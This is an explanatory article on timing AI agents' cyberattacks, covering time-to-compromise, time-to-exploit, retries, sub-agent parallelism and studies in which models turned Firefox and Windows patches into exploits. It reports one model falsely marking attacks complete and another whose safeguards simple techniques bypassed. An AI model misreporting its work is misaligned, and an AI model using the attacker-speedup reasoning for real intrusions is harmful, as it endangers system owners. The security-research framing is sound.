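# How fast AI agents break into computer systems: time-to-compromise and elapsed time

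## What is timed when an AI agent attacks a computer system

Time-to-compromise is the time from an attacker's first access to a target until the attacker reaches a stated level of control over it. Security researchers have used it since at least the mid-2000s to estimate how well systems hold up against human attackers. They now apply it, along with several related measures, to AI agents that break into computers on their own. These measures have similar names and people often quote them together, but they start and stop at different events, so a figure in minutes and a figure in days can both be correct for the same attack.

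### Flaws, fixes, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets a person do something the system's rules forbid. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, distinguishes between a vulnerable product and a vulnerable installation of it. A version of Windows can contain a flaw while a server running that version is safe because of its configuration. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects the flaw. After the maker publishes a patch, each owner has to install it.

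CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which includes code that merely demonstrates the flaw. Timed experiments need a more precise definition. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes exploits from proofs of concept. In the study, a proof of concept is code that triggers the flaw, for example by making the program crash, which shows that the attacker has located the flaw and can trigger it on demand. An exploit must also give the attacker control.

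An N-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known and has a fix, but remains unpatched on some systems. Definitions of "zero-day" vary. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic use it for a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's cases, uses it for a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. A flaw that its maker has announced but not yet fixed, and that criminals are already exploiting, is therefore a zero-day by Google's definition but not by Anthropic's. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), posted on a Google forum, describes how Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, classifies flaws only by when they were first exploited. Under that rule, a flaw first attacked a day before its patch still counts as a zero-day, even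 if most of its victims are attacked months later by people who worked from the patch.

An AI agent is a language model with tools. The model by itself only produces text. METR, a research non-profit, describes the usual arrangement in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of its measurements of AI systems. A program called a scaffold gives the model tools and manages a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit. The limit is often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one).

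### The usual order of events

In the textbook case, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a fix. At disclosure, the maker publishes the fix with an advisory, a short notice about the flaw and the versions it affects. Attackers can now compare the old and new versions of the software and work out the flaw from what changed. They build a proof of concept, then an exploit. They look for organisations that still run the old version and deliver the exploit to one of them.

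If the attack works, the attackers gain first access, typically a foothold on one machine with limited rights. They then try to gain fuller rights on that machine and move onto others, which is called lateral movement. If nobody stops them, they end up with an administrator's control of the whole network. Meanwhile, owners are installing the patch, each on their own schedule. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) give ordinary reasons for delay in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST. An organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, update other software that interacts with it, or train its staff.

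Real cases don't always follow this order. A maker may announce a flaw days or months before it has a patch. In open-source software, anyone can often see the corrected code before the official notice appears, though *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers flaws in Java libraries, also includes cases where the notice came before the fix. Some intruders need no exploit because they log in with a stolen password. Times measured from disclosure don't apply to these intrusions, but times measured from first access still do.

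### One attack, five numbers

Here is an invented attack. The software maker, the university and the parcel company are all fictional.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The maker of a file-sharing server publishes an advisory and a patch |
| Monday 11:00 | An attacker gives both to an AI agent |
| Monday 13:00 | The agent can crash a test copy of the server |
| Monday 20:00 | The agent has an exploit that runs commands on the test copy |
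| Tuesday 15:00 | The attacker uses the exploit for the first time, on a university whose logs record it |
| Thursday 01:00 | The exploit gives the agent a foothold on a parcel company's server |
| Thursday 01:45 | The agent moves onto a second machine at the company |
| Thursday 07:00 | The agent has an administrator's control of the company's network |
| Next Monday 21:00 | The company installs the patch |

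The standard measures cut this week up as follows.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development time | Work begins on the patch or advisory | An exploit works in a test | 9 hours |
| Time-to-exploit | Public disclosure | First observed use in an attack | 30 hours |
| Time-to-compromise | First access to the target | A stated level of control (here, the network) | 6 hours |
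| Breakout time | First foothold | Movement onto another machine | 45 minutes |
| Patch gap | The fix becomes public | Installation on a given system | 180 hours |

The five results do not add up to the length of the attack, because some of the intervals overlap and others have gaps between them. The attacker gained control of the parcel company's network 70 hours after the advisory. Exploit development and the intrusion took 15 of those hours. In the other 55, the attacker had not yet noticed the advisory, was choosing targets, or was asleep. If the agent had done its 15 hours of work ten times as fast, the total would have fallen from 70 hours to 56.5.

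The measures also differ in what they describe. Exploit development time describes the attacker, and outsiders rarely see it except in an experiment. Time-to-exploit describes the flaw in the product, and it ends at the first attack anywhere in the world. The other three describe one organisation. If the parcel company had installed the patch on Wednesday evening, this exploit would have failed there, but the time-to-exploit would still have been 30 hours.

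Published figures do not always use these endpoints, and time-to-exploit varies most. Google Cloud's yearly report on intrusions, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), treats a negative value as exploitation before the patch, so its clock starts at the patch, not at disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, start "time to exploit" at the earliest evidence of discovery, report or disclosure, and list "disclosure to exploit" as a separate interval. A value counted from disclosure is negative if an attack came before disclosure. If another group had used the file-sharing flaw at 09:00 on the Saturday before the advisory, the 30 hours would become minus 48 hours.

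The end point of that clock is also uncertain, because it depends on someone noticing the exploitation. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, warn that first exploitation dates often stay private and that some exploitation goes unseen. If the university had kept no logs, the first recorded use would be the break-in at the parcel company, and the same flaw would have a time-to-exploit of 64 hours. Many records give only the day, so when an attack and a fix share a date, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat their order as unknown and the interval as anywhere from minus one day to plus one day.

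The *2026 Global Threat Report*, from the security company CrowdStrike, uses the endpoints in the table for breakout time. Time-to-compromise has an older and broader meaning. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) define it as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of privilege on a system component. Their model includes the time spent finding or writing an exploit if the attacker doesn't already have a usable one. By that definition, time-to-compromise includes at least part of the agent's nine hours on Monday. The definition of the patch gap also varies. Mozilla puts Firefox fixes in public source code before it ships them to users. Xiao and colleagues measure the Firefox gap from the public fix to the release, which excludes any further days before a user restarts the browser.

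### Contests and ranges

Many timings of AI agents come from tests, and two formats are the most common. One is the capture-the-flag contest, in which the organisers prepare a program, a website or a small system with a flaw in it and hide a secret string, the flag, where only someone who has broken in can read it. The player submits the string to prove success, and the organisers can record the time. Each task is usually self-contained. The time taken to solve one is similar to an exploit development time, except that the player may have no advisory to work from and has to find the flaw first.

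A cyber range is a mock network on which the attacker must carry out a long chain of steps across several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges alongside a suite of self-contained tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the ranges as small, undefended company networks in which the agent starts with initial access. One range involves a simulated attack of 32 steps. A time measured on such a range is a time-to-compromise in the narrow sense, for a network with no active defenders.

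### Elapsed time, working time and time horizon

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is the time between a stated start and a stated end, including waiting and failed attempts. Working time is only the hours a person or program spends on the task. An analyst who works from nine to five on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday works 24 hours over 56 elapsed hours. An agent can work through the night, so its two figures tend to be closer, though its run is also a mix of generating text, running tools and waiting. When several copies work in parallel, working time can exceed elapsed time. For example, four agents running for three hours do twelve hours of work.

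Reports do not always specify which of these they measure. McQueen and colleagues treat time-to-compromise as a measure of effort and count eight hours as one working day. They based one value in their model on an earlier experiment in which pairs of attackers needed about four hours on average. They could not tell whether four hours was the time for the whole attack or the time each member had put in, for a total of eight. They chose eight, in their words "somewhat arbitrarily".

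Time horizon causes more confusion than any of these, because its unit is hours and it does not measure speed. METR first establishes how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, the human-equivalent time. It then records which tasks a given model completes and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human-equivalent time of the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. AISI works with the stricter 80% horizon for cyber tasks, the task length at which p is 0.8, and allows each attempt a fixed token budget. It has timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the remainder.

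That formula does not include the agent's own running time. A model with a 20-hour horizon succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that would take a skilled person 20 hours. It might finish one such task in fifteen minutes, if the solution is a short program that it gets right on the first try, and spend two days on another where every test of an idea means waiting for a slow process. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact times because these vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the company whose computers run the model. The horizon is also not a limit on how long an agent can keep working unaided, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. If the horizon doubles, the agent can complete harder attacks, but the time an attack takes has to be measured separately.

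### What to ask of a reported time

The measured time of an attack depends on when the clock starts. In the invented attack, the agent took nine hours to produce its exploit, counted from when it received the advisory, or eleven hours counted from the advisory's publication. Experiments nearly always start the clock when the agent receives its material, because the researcher gives it the right patch and tells it to begin. A real attacker must first notice that the patch exists and decide that it is worth the effort.

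The definition of success matters at least as much. The nine-hour time would have been two hours if a crash had counted as success. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues tested exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, rather than the full browser. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code confined to the engine cannot reach, and it had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. On Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, the account with full control of the machine. For intrusions, "compromised" may mean one server or every system the company owns. The agent at the parcel company may have had full control of the first server within ten minutes, but it needed six hours to compromise the network.

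Reported times can easily leave out preparation. In the Windows tests, the agent received files in which software had already translated the program into more readable code and marked what the patch changed. Producing those files took about two hours in total, which were not counted. The agent also had a live test machine running exactly the vulnerable version. Neither is an unfair advantage, since a capable attacker could arrange both, but the attacker's elapsed time would include the time spent arranging them.

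Then there are the failures. For each Firefox flaw, Xiao and colleagues plot the fastest success out of three attempts, which is a reasonable guide to what an attacker running three copies at once could achieve and a poor guide to a typical attempt. Suppose that attempts are independent, that each succeeds with probability p, that a success takes S hours and that a failure takes F. An attacker who runs them one after another should expect to wait

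S + F × (1 − p)/p

hours for the first success. With one success in four, one hour per success and three hours per failure, that comes to ten hours, for an exploit that a chart of successful runs would show at one. Human times have the same problem. METR averages only the attempts in which people succeeded, partly because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Its note concedes that if a failed attempt of several hours counted as evidence that the task takes longer than that, the human times would go up.

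## How an agent's elapsed time is made up

An agent works in a loop, so the length of one run is a sum over the turns of that loop. If turn i takes gᵢ seconds of generation, uᵢ seconds of tool time and wᵢ seconds of waiting, for instance for a person's approval or a busy server, a run of n turns has a serial latency of

T = (g₁ + u₁ + w₁) + (g₂ + u₂ + w₂) + … + (gₙ + uₙ + wₙ)

In an invented attack of 200 turns, each turn takes 10 seconds of generation and 6 seconds of tool time. The agent also waits ten minutes at three points for a person to approve the next step, as happened in a real attack on the print-management software PaperCut. Generation takes 2,000 seconds, tools 1,200 and waiting 1,800, for a total of 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. A model that generates text twice as fast would save 1,000 seconds, or only 20%. Even with instant generation, the attack would take 50 minutes.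 Dropping the three approvals would save almost as much time as instant generation, without a better model. A more capable model could also save time by needing fewer turns. For example, halving the turns would save 1,600 seconds.

### Generation, tools and waiting

Time per step varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, up to June 2026. Across about 357,000 steps, the average step took 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool use. At that rate, 200 steps would take 94 minutes, not counting any wait for approval. But the median step took only 4.9 seconds of generation and 0.1 seconds of tool use, and 200 of those would take about 17 minutes. Most of the gap comes from a few slow tool calls. Calls lasting over a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time.

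In the same logs, the median generation speed in ordinary use was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude models and 33.9 for Codex, including the delay before the first token. Codex slowed from about 43 to about 29 tokens per second as its input per step grew from roughly 12,000–23,000 tokens to 185,000. An agent's input also grows during a long intrusion as tool output accumulates, so its later turns are probably slower than its first ones.

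Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time developers waited for an answer. The split is quite different for other workloads. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model took 71–98% of the time on a set of benchmarks. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an agent that runs research experiments spent 90% of its time waiting for the experiments.

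*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of elapsed time for attacks. It covers 400 attacks on identically configured servers, 100 with each of four models, over about 60 hours in March 2026. Each server had three services, each with a deliberate weakness: a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anyone. The prompt presented the job as an authorised test and listed the tools and the order of work. Each run could last up to 25 steps, and the scaffold cut off any command after five minutes.

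In the median run, text generation took 4.5% of the clock time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 11.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for qwen2.5-coder, a small model running locally. Running tools took most of the remaining time. The command that took the most time tried to copy the whole database and repeatedly hit the five-minute limit. If Gemini had generated text twice as fast, its median run would have been about 2% shorter. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, and a stronger one might have abandoned the slow command sooner.

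The time per turn also seems to rise with the difficulty of the target. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent PentestGPT v2 took a median of 12 model calls and 3.2 minutes on small web challenges, 87 calls and 42 minutes on single practice machines, and 234 calls and 186 minutes on a Windows network of five machines. These medians work out at roughly 16, 29 and 48 seconds per call.

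Counting an agent's decisions is a poor way to estimate how long it will take. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of PentestGPT three times against one easy practice machine. It made exactly three planning decisions each time, yet the runs took from 2.2 to 11.5 minutes. The scaffold also affects elapsed time. When they gave an older version a set of notes to maintain, its reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds, while the number of cycles stayed the same.

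### Failed attempts and retries

The invented attack takes 83 minutes if the first attempt works. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 40% chance of working, takes the full 83 minutes whether or not it succeeds, and is independent of the others. An attacker who retries until one succeeds needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, or about three and a half hours. An attacker who starts five copies at once has a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of at least one success within 83 minutes. Someone making the attempts one after another would need to allow nearly seven hours for the same 92%. Running the five copies at once always uses those seven hours of agent time, even if one attempt would have been enough.

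However, failed runs often differ in length from successful ones. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out what compiled programs do, failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. If failures took six times as long as the 83-minute success, retrying one run at a time until one succeeded would take nearly 14 hours on average. An attacker who knew this would stop long attempts early and start again.

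Erdem's runs show how much failures can change a comparison. In the table, "full success" means that the agent exploited all three services. The time per run is the length of each batch of 100 runs, including short pauses between runs, divided by 100. The last column is the same length divided by the number of full successes, which is the average time an attacker would have needed to get one full success by retrying serially.

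| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Minutes per run | Minutes per full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 12.5 | 22 |
| qwen2.5-coder | 25 | 3.3 | 13 |

The qwen model had the shortest runs, largely because it stopped early. In 52 of them, it marked the attack complete with at least one service still untouched. Its runs were less than half as long as Gemini's, but it took longer per full success. The 22-minute figure for GPT-4o-mini overstates its time to success, because 49 of its 56 successful runs continued to the step limit after all three services were compromised.

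### When attempts are not independent

The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. One reason is that a success rate usually averages over many targets. A rate of 40% could mean that the agent has a 40% chance on every target, or that it always breaks into 40% of targets and never into the others, in which case five attempts are no better than one. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of the targets and never on the other half. Its first attempt on a random target still has a 40% chance. If that attempt fails, the target is more likely to be one the agent can't break into, so the chance on the second attempt falls to 13%. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is only about 50%.

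Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts it with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, and includes differences between tasks in the calculation. If target j has its own success rate pⱼ, then pass@k over all targets is the average of 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ. When success rates differ between targets and k is greater than 1, this average is lower than the result of putting the overall success rate into the same formula.

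Repeated attempts can solve far fewer tasks than they would if every task had the same, independent chance of success on each attempt. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on software with a visual interface, GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of the game-building tasks on its first attempt. Under that assumption it would have solved 61% after two attempts and 76% after three, but it reached 58.6% and 62.1%. The third attempt added only one task, and of the 18 tasks the model solved at least once, it solved ten every time. These are programming tasks, but there is no obvious reason to expect the targets of break-ins to vary less in difficulty.

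Attempts can also fail together. During Erdem's Claude runs, Anthropic's servers were overloaded and rejected 91 of 1,135 calls. The scaffold did not retry them, so the rejections cut short 39 of the 100 runs. After one rejected call, the next failed 88% of the time. Five copies started during an overload would therefore probably all have stopped, regardless of each copy's own chance of success. Running copies simultaneously can also cause some of the delay. *JS²* (2026) reports that once enough runs shared a model server, waiting in a queue overtook text generation as the main delay.

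On a single target, the copies may interfere with each other. *Cochise* (2026), a scaffold for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), must handle the side effects of an agent's own actions. One copy might lock an account or crash a service that the other four need, or set off an alarm that leads the defenders to block them all.

Serial attempts have an advantage here because the attacker can use what it learned from earlier ones. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes testing repeated runs both with and without such a memory. In Erdem's experiment, runs shared some memory by accident. A database-testing tool kept its saved results, so 398 of the 400 runs could reuse findings from an earlier one, which saved an estimated 5 to 30 seconds. That is a large saving compared with one of the study's most striking results, a first exploit after about 15 to 30 seconds.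 For Claude and Gemini, the first exploit was typically the tool's report that the database was open to attack, which was the step that the saved results sped up. On a fresh server, this step might have taken twice as long, and it did not yet give the agent control of the machine.

### Splitting the work on one target

Five full copies of an attack repeat much of the same work. An attacker can instead split the job among sub-agents that report to a main agent. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), a coordinating agent assigns practical steps to sub-agents that share one virtual machine, and another agent checks whether the weaknesses they find are real. ARTEMIS, an agent that researchers have timed against professional testers, also uses sub-agents.

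Sub-agents can work in parallel on tasks that don't depend on each other, such as examining separate services, searching different sections of a website, reading different files, or testing rival ideas about the same flaw. A step that needs another step's result has to wait for it. On one practice machine in Deng and colleagues' tests, the agent had to get past a web login, run code on the server, and then go through two users' accounts to reach the administrator's. Ten sub-agents can all look for a way into the first account, but none can use the second account's password until one finds it.

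According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), multi-agent systems typically keep a graph of which subtasks depend on which. The longest chain of dependent tasks sets a minimum time that no number of sub-agents can reduce. Steps that run in parallel take as long as the slowest of them plus the time for coordination, as *EffGen* (2026) states for agents in general. Suppose that 40 minutes of the invented 83-minute attack are spent examining four services for ten minutes each, and the other 43 minutes are a chain of dependent steps. Four sub-agents could examine the services in ten minutes. With three more minutes to brief them and combine their findings, the attack would take 56 minutes.

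Running tool calls in parallel can save less time within a single agent's run. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15–25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could have run at the same time as the previous call. For the rest, the agent needed the previous result to choose its next command.

The best controlled comparison of one agent with several comes from programming. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol build whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to sub-agents. On 30 tasks where the tests checked each module separately, sub-agents cut the mean time from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes. On 30 others, where the tests ran the finished program as a whole, the mean was 40.2 minutes with sub-agents and 39.3 without. Sub-agents multiplied the cost by 3.8 in the first set and 3.2 in the second. In the second set, the main agent wrote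 the file that joined the modules later than a single agent did, and nothing could pass a test before that file existed. In an intrusion, too, separate findings are worth little until someone combines them into a route. But one good finding can make all the other work unnecessary, so a wide search may help an attacker more than it helped in these programming tasks.

It is easier to measure how much of an agent's work runs in parallel than how useful that work is. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines parallelism gain as the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the clock time of the task. A value of 4 means that about four calls were running at once on average, but they could come from four sub-agents doing the same scan.

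### Which runs a reported time counts

Suppose that an agent makes ten attempts on one target with a limit of three hours. Four succeed, after 40, 60, 100 and 130 minutes, and six are still going when time runs out. A researcher could truthfully report any of these times:

| What the researcher reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Fastest run | 40 minutes |
| Median of the successful runs | 80 minutes |
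| Mean length of all runs, up to the limit | 141 minutes |
| Median time to success, with failed runs as unfinished | More than 180 minutes |
| Expected wait with serial retries | Nearly 6 hours |

The fastest run tends to get faster as the number of attempts grows, even if the agent stays the same. This affects Xiao and colleagues' Firefox times, each of which is the fastest success of three attempts. The median time of the successes can make a worse agent look faster. If the agent had also failed on the runs that took 100 and 130 minutes, the median would have dropped from 80 to 50 minutes.

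A survival curve avoids both problems by plotting the share of runs that have not yet succeeded at each moment. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier curve, starts at 100%. Each time a run succeeds, the curve drops to its current value times 1 − d/n, where n is the number of runs still under way and d is the number that succeed at that moment. For the ten runs, the curve falls to 60% by 130 minutes and stays there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such curves for the step at which an agent ends its task, and keeps agents that reach the 20-step limit in the data as unfinished.

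The method can also handle a run that an outage cuts short. If an outage had stopped one of the six failures at 50 minutes, that run would count in n for the success at 40 minutes and then drop out, and the curve would end at 56%. This is valid only if the interruption was unrelated to the agent's chance of success. An agent that gives up after 50 minutes has failed, and removing its run in the same way would overstate the attack's reliability.

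In Erdem's runs, Claude's success rate was 61% if the runs cut short by the outage are counted as failures, and 100% if they are excluded, because every other run succeeded. The 61% figure describes an attacker who depended on Anthropic's service that night and whose scaffold didn't retry. The 100% figure is probably closer for an attacker with a better scaffold.

Lovelace and colleagues exclude runs that ended because of a crash, a refusal by the model's provider, or a budget limit reached while the agent was still making progress. Their newer agent took control in every remaining run on two harder practice machines, averaging 27 and 21 minutes without the added notes. In three runs on a longer target, with a different model, the agent used up its 60 decisions each time without getting in. The averages do not include these three runs.

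Whether a run counts as a failure depends on the time limit and on what the clock includes. *CheckerBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, excludes queues and maintenance pauses from its time limits and counts any run still unfinished at the limit as a failure. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests models on breaking encryption schemes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks within two hours and 47 with sixteen hours.

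## Experiments that time agents from a published patch to a working exploit

Researchers measure exploit development time by giving an agent the patch for a flaw and a copy of the vulnerable software, then timing how long it takes to build a working exploit. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a June 2026 Anthropic study by Xiao and colleagues, the strongest model built its first exploit for Firefox's script engine in just under an hour. It built 16 exploits in total, eight for Firefox and eight for Windows. Another group later gave an agent the harder task of attacking the complete Firefox browser, and its fastest success took about 12 hours.

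### Earlier experiments

Before 2026, most experiments recorded whether an agent succeeded, not how long it took. In 2024, for example, Daniel Kang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of known flaws and measured how many it could exploit. The agent exploited 87% of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none.

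CVE-Genie, the system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), divides the job of reproducing a flaw among several agents. They start from the flaw's CVE entry, its numbered record in a public catalogue. *AXE* (2026) points out that some of these entries include details of how to exploit the flaw. If timing starts when the agents receive such an entry, the measured time leaves out work that a person has already done.

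In August 2025, the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet said that their AI system could produce a working exploit for a newly published flaw in 10 to 15 minutes. In that time, the system read the advisory and the patch, wrote an exploit and a vulnerable application to test it on, and checked that the exploit failed against the patched version. An attack on someone else's system could take longer, because the attacker doesn't get to write the application.

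### Firefox: from patch to crash to exploit

Xiao and colleagues started with 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, from the February and March 2026 releases. The fixes had been public for at least 90 days, so the experiment re-enacted an attack on a fresh patch. They tested six models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. They also tested Anthropic's public models with the safeguards turned off.

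For each patch, the agent received the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. Both builds included AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report when the program misuses memory. The agent did not get the advisory, the private bug report or Mozilla's test for the fix, which could have shown it how to trigger the flaw. It had a shell and a text editor but no internet access.

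The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old build but not the new one. Each model had three trials per flaw and three million tokens per trial. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. Its first crash took about 12 minutes, 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, managed 11 in about 80 minutes, and the older Opus 4.5 managed two. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* puts Opus 4.8's first crash at 8 minutes, faster than Mythos Preview's.

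In the second stage, each model started from its own fastest proof of concept for a flaw and tried to turn it into an exploit, again with three trials of three million tokens. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other models produced none. The gap between the two best models was much wider for exploits (eight to two) than for crashes (14 to 11).

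Each of these exploit times combines two separate runs. Xiao and colleagues added a flaw's fastest crash time to its fastest exploit time, so no single run went from patch to exploit in under an hour. An attacker could get close to the same result by running three copies of the agent at the first stage and giving the first working crash to three more. The crash times may be too long, because the clock ran until the agent declared itself finished rather than stopping when the crash first worked.

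Using the fastest trial matters less when a model almost always succeeds. Xiao and colleagues tested reliability by running the crash stage 50 times per flaw with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on one each. For those seven flaws, an attacker could expect a single run of Mythos Preview to produce a crash, though the time it took might vary. The exploit stage had only three trials per flaw, so the model's reliability there is much less certain.

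### Windows: the same task without source code

Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private, so an attacker has to compare compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Every tested model's training data ends before then, so no model could have read about the flaws in training. All 21 let someone with an ordinary account gain more rights, so an attacker would already need access to the machine to use them.

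The agent received the old and new programs, a prepared comparison of the two, public files that match function names to addresses, and Microsoft's short advisory. The researchers set its test machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. Their software checked an exploit by rebuilding it and running it on a fresh machine. A language model then looked for cheating and confirmed that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

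Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 came within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Only Mythos Preview went on to take full control of the machine, which it did with eight of the flaws for $15,700. In several trials, Opus 4.8 located the kernel in memory and could read and write the kernel's memory, but it couldn't combine these steps into a working exploit.

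Press reports disagree about how long the eight Windows exploits took, and Xiao and colleagues give no figure in their text. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos Preview finished all of them within 18 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) put the longest at about 5.7 hours. The Axios figure is so close to the six-hour limit for crashes that it probably refers to the crashes, which would make 18 hours the better figure for exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* mistakenly reports the 18 crashes as 18 exploits, "the first in 31 minutes". Only eight of the flaws led to exploits, and the 31 minutes is the time to a blue screen.

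### What the clock covers

"All within six hours" could mean that one agent finished the whole list in six hours, or that the slowest of the 18 crashes took six hours. The caption of that chart does not define how time was measured. The other three timed charts measure time separately for each flaw. The chart of Firefox crashes, for example, takes the fastest trial for each flaw and sorts the flaws by time.

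The reported times are also too short for the crashes to have been produced one after another. If the fastest Firefox crash took 12 minutes, 13 in a row would take at least 156 minutes, but the reported time is 40 minutes. On Windows, if the fastest crash took 31 minutes, 18 in a row would take at least 9.3 hours, but the reported time is six hours. The six hours is therefore almost certainly the time for the slowest crash, and an attacker would have to start every task at once to have all 18 by then. With 21 flaws and three trials each, that would require 63 agents, each with a Windows machine to test on.

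An afternoon is enough for the crashes and the easier exploits, but even with every task running at once, the last Firefox exploit took roughly 12 hours, and the last Windows exploit may have taken 18. These times weaken the study's claim that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon".

An attacker who needs only one exploit can stop at the first success, but can't know in advance which flaw will produce it. Mythos Preview never exploited 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so an attacker who tried the flaws one at a time could easily spend the first day on several of those 13.

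The results leave out preparation time. Work on the Windows files took two hours, or about six minutes per flaw. An attacker who prepared each flaw's files separately and in parallel would have had the first crash after about 37 minutes instead of 31, and one who prepared all the files first would have had it after two and a half hours. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues reused test software from an earlier project with Mozilla, and the results don't include the time spent building it.

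### An attack on the complete browser

The Firefox exploits in the Anthropic study attacked the script engine in isolation. In the real browser, further protections confine the engine, so an attacker who controls it may still be unable to read the user's files. The agent also did not have to identify which change was the security fix. Mozilla's public source code contains many other changes, and Mozilla describes its security fixes there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

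An experiment by the research group Epoch AI included both of these steps. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic had already warned about this model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it could build complete exploits and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the Epoch experiment is a useful outside check.

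The agent got a Firefox release, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that release. Its instructions were to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. It worked alone, picking out the security fixes and deciding which flaws to combine. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

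GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took about 12 hours, and each attempt was limited to 48 hours. Attacks cost about $1,000 per release. None of the companies that ran the model for the researchers blocked the work, but the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

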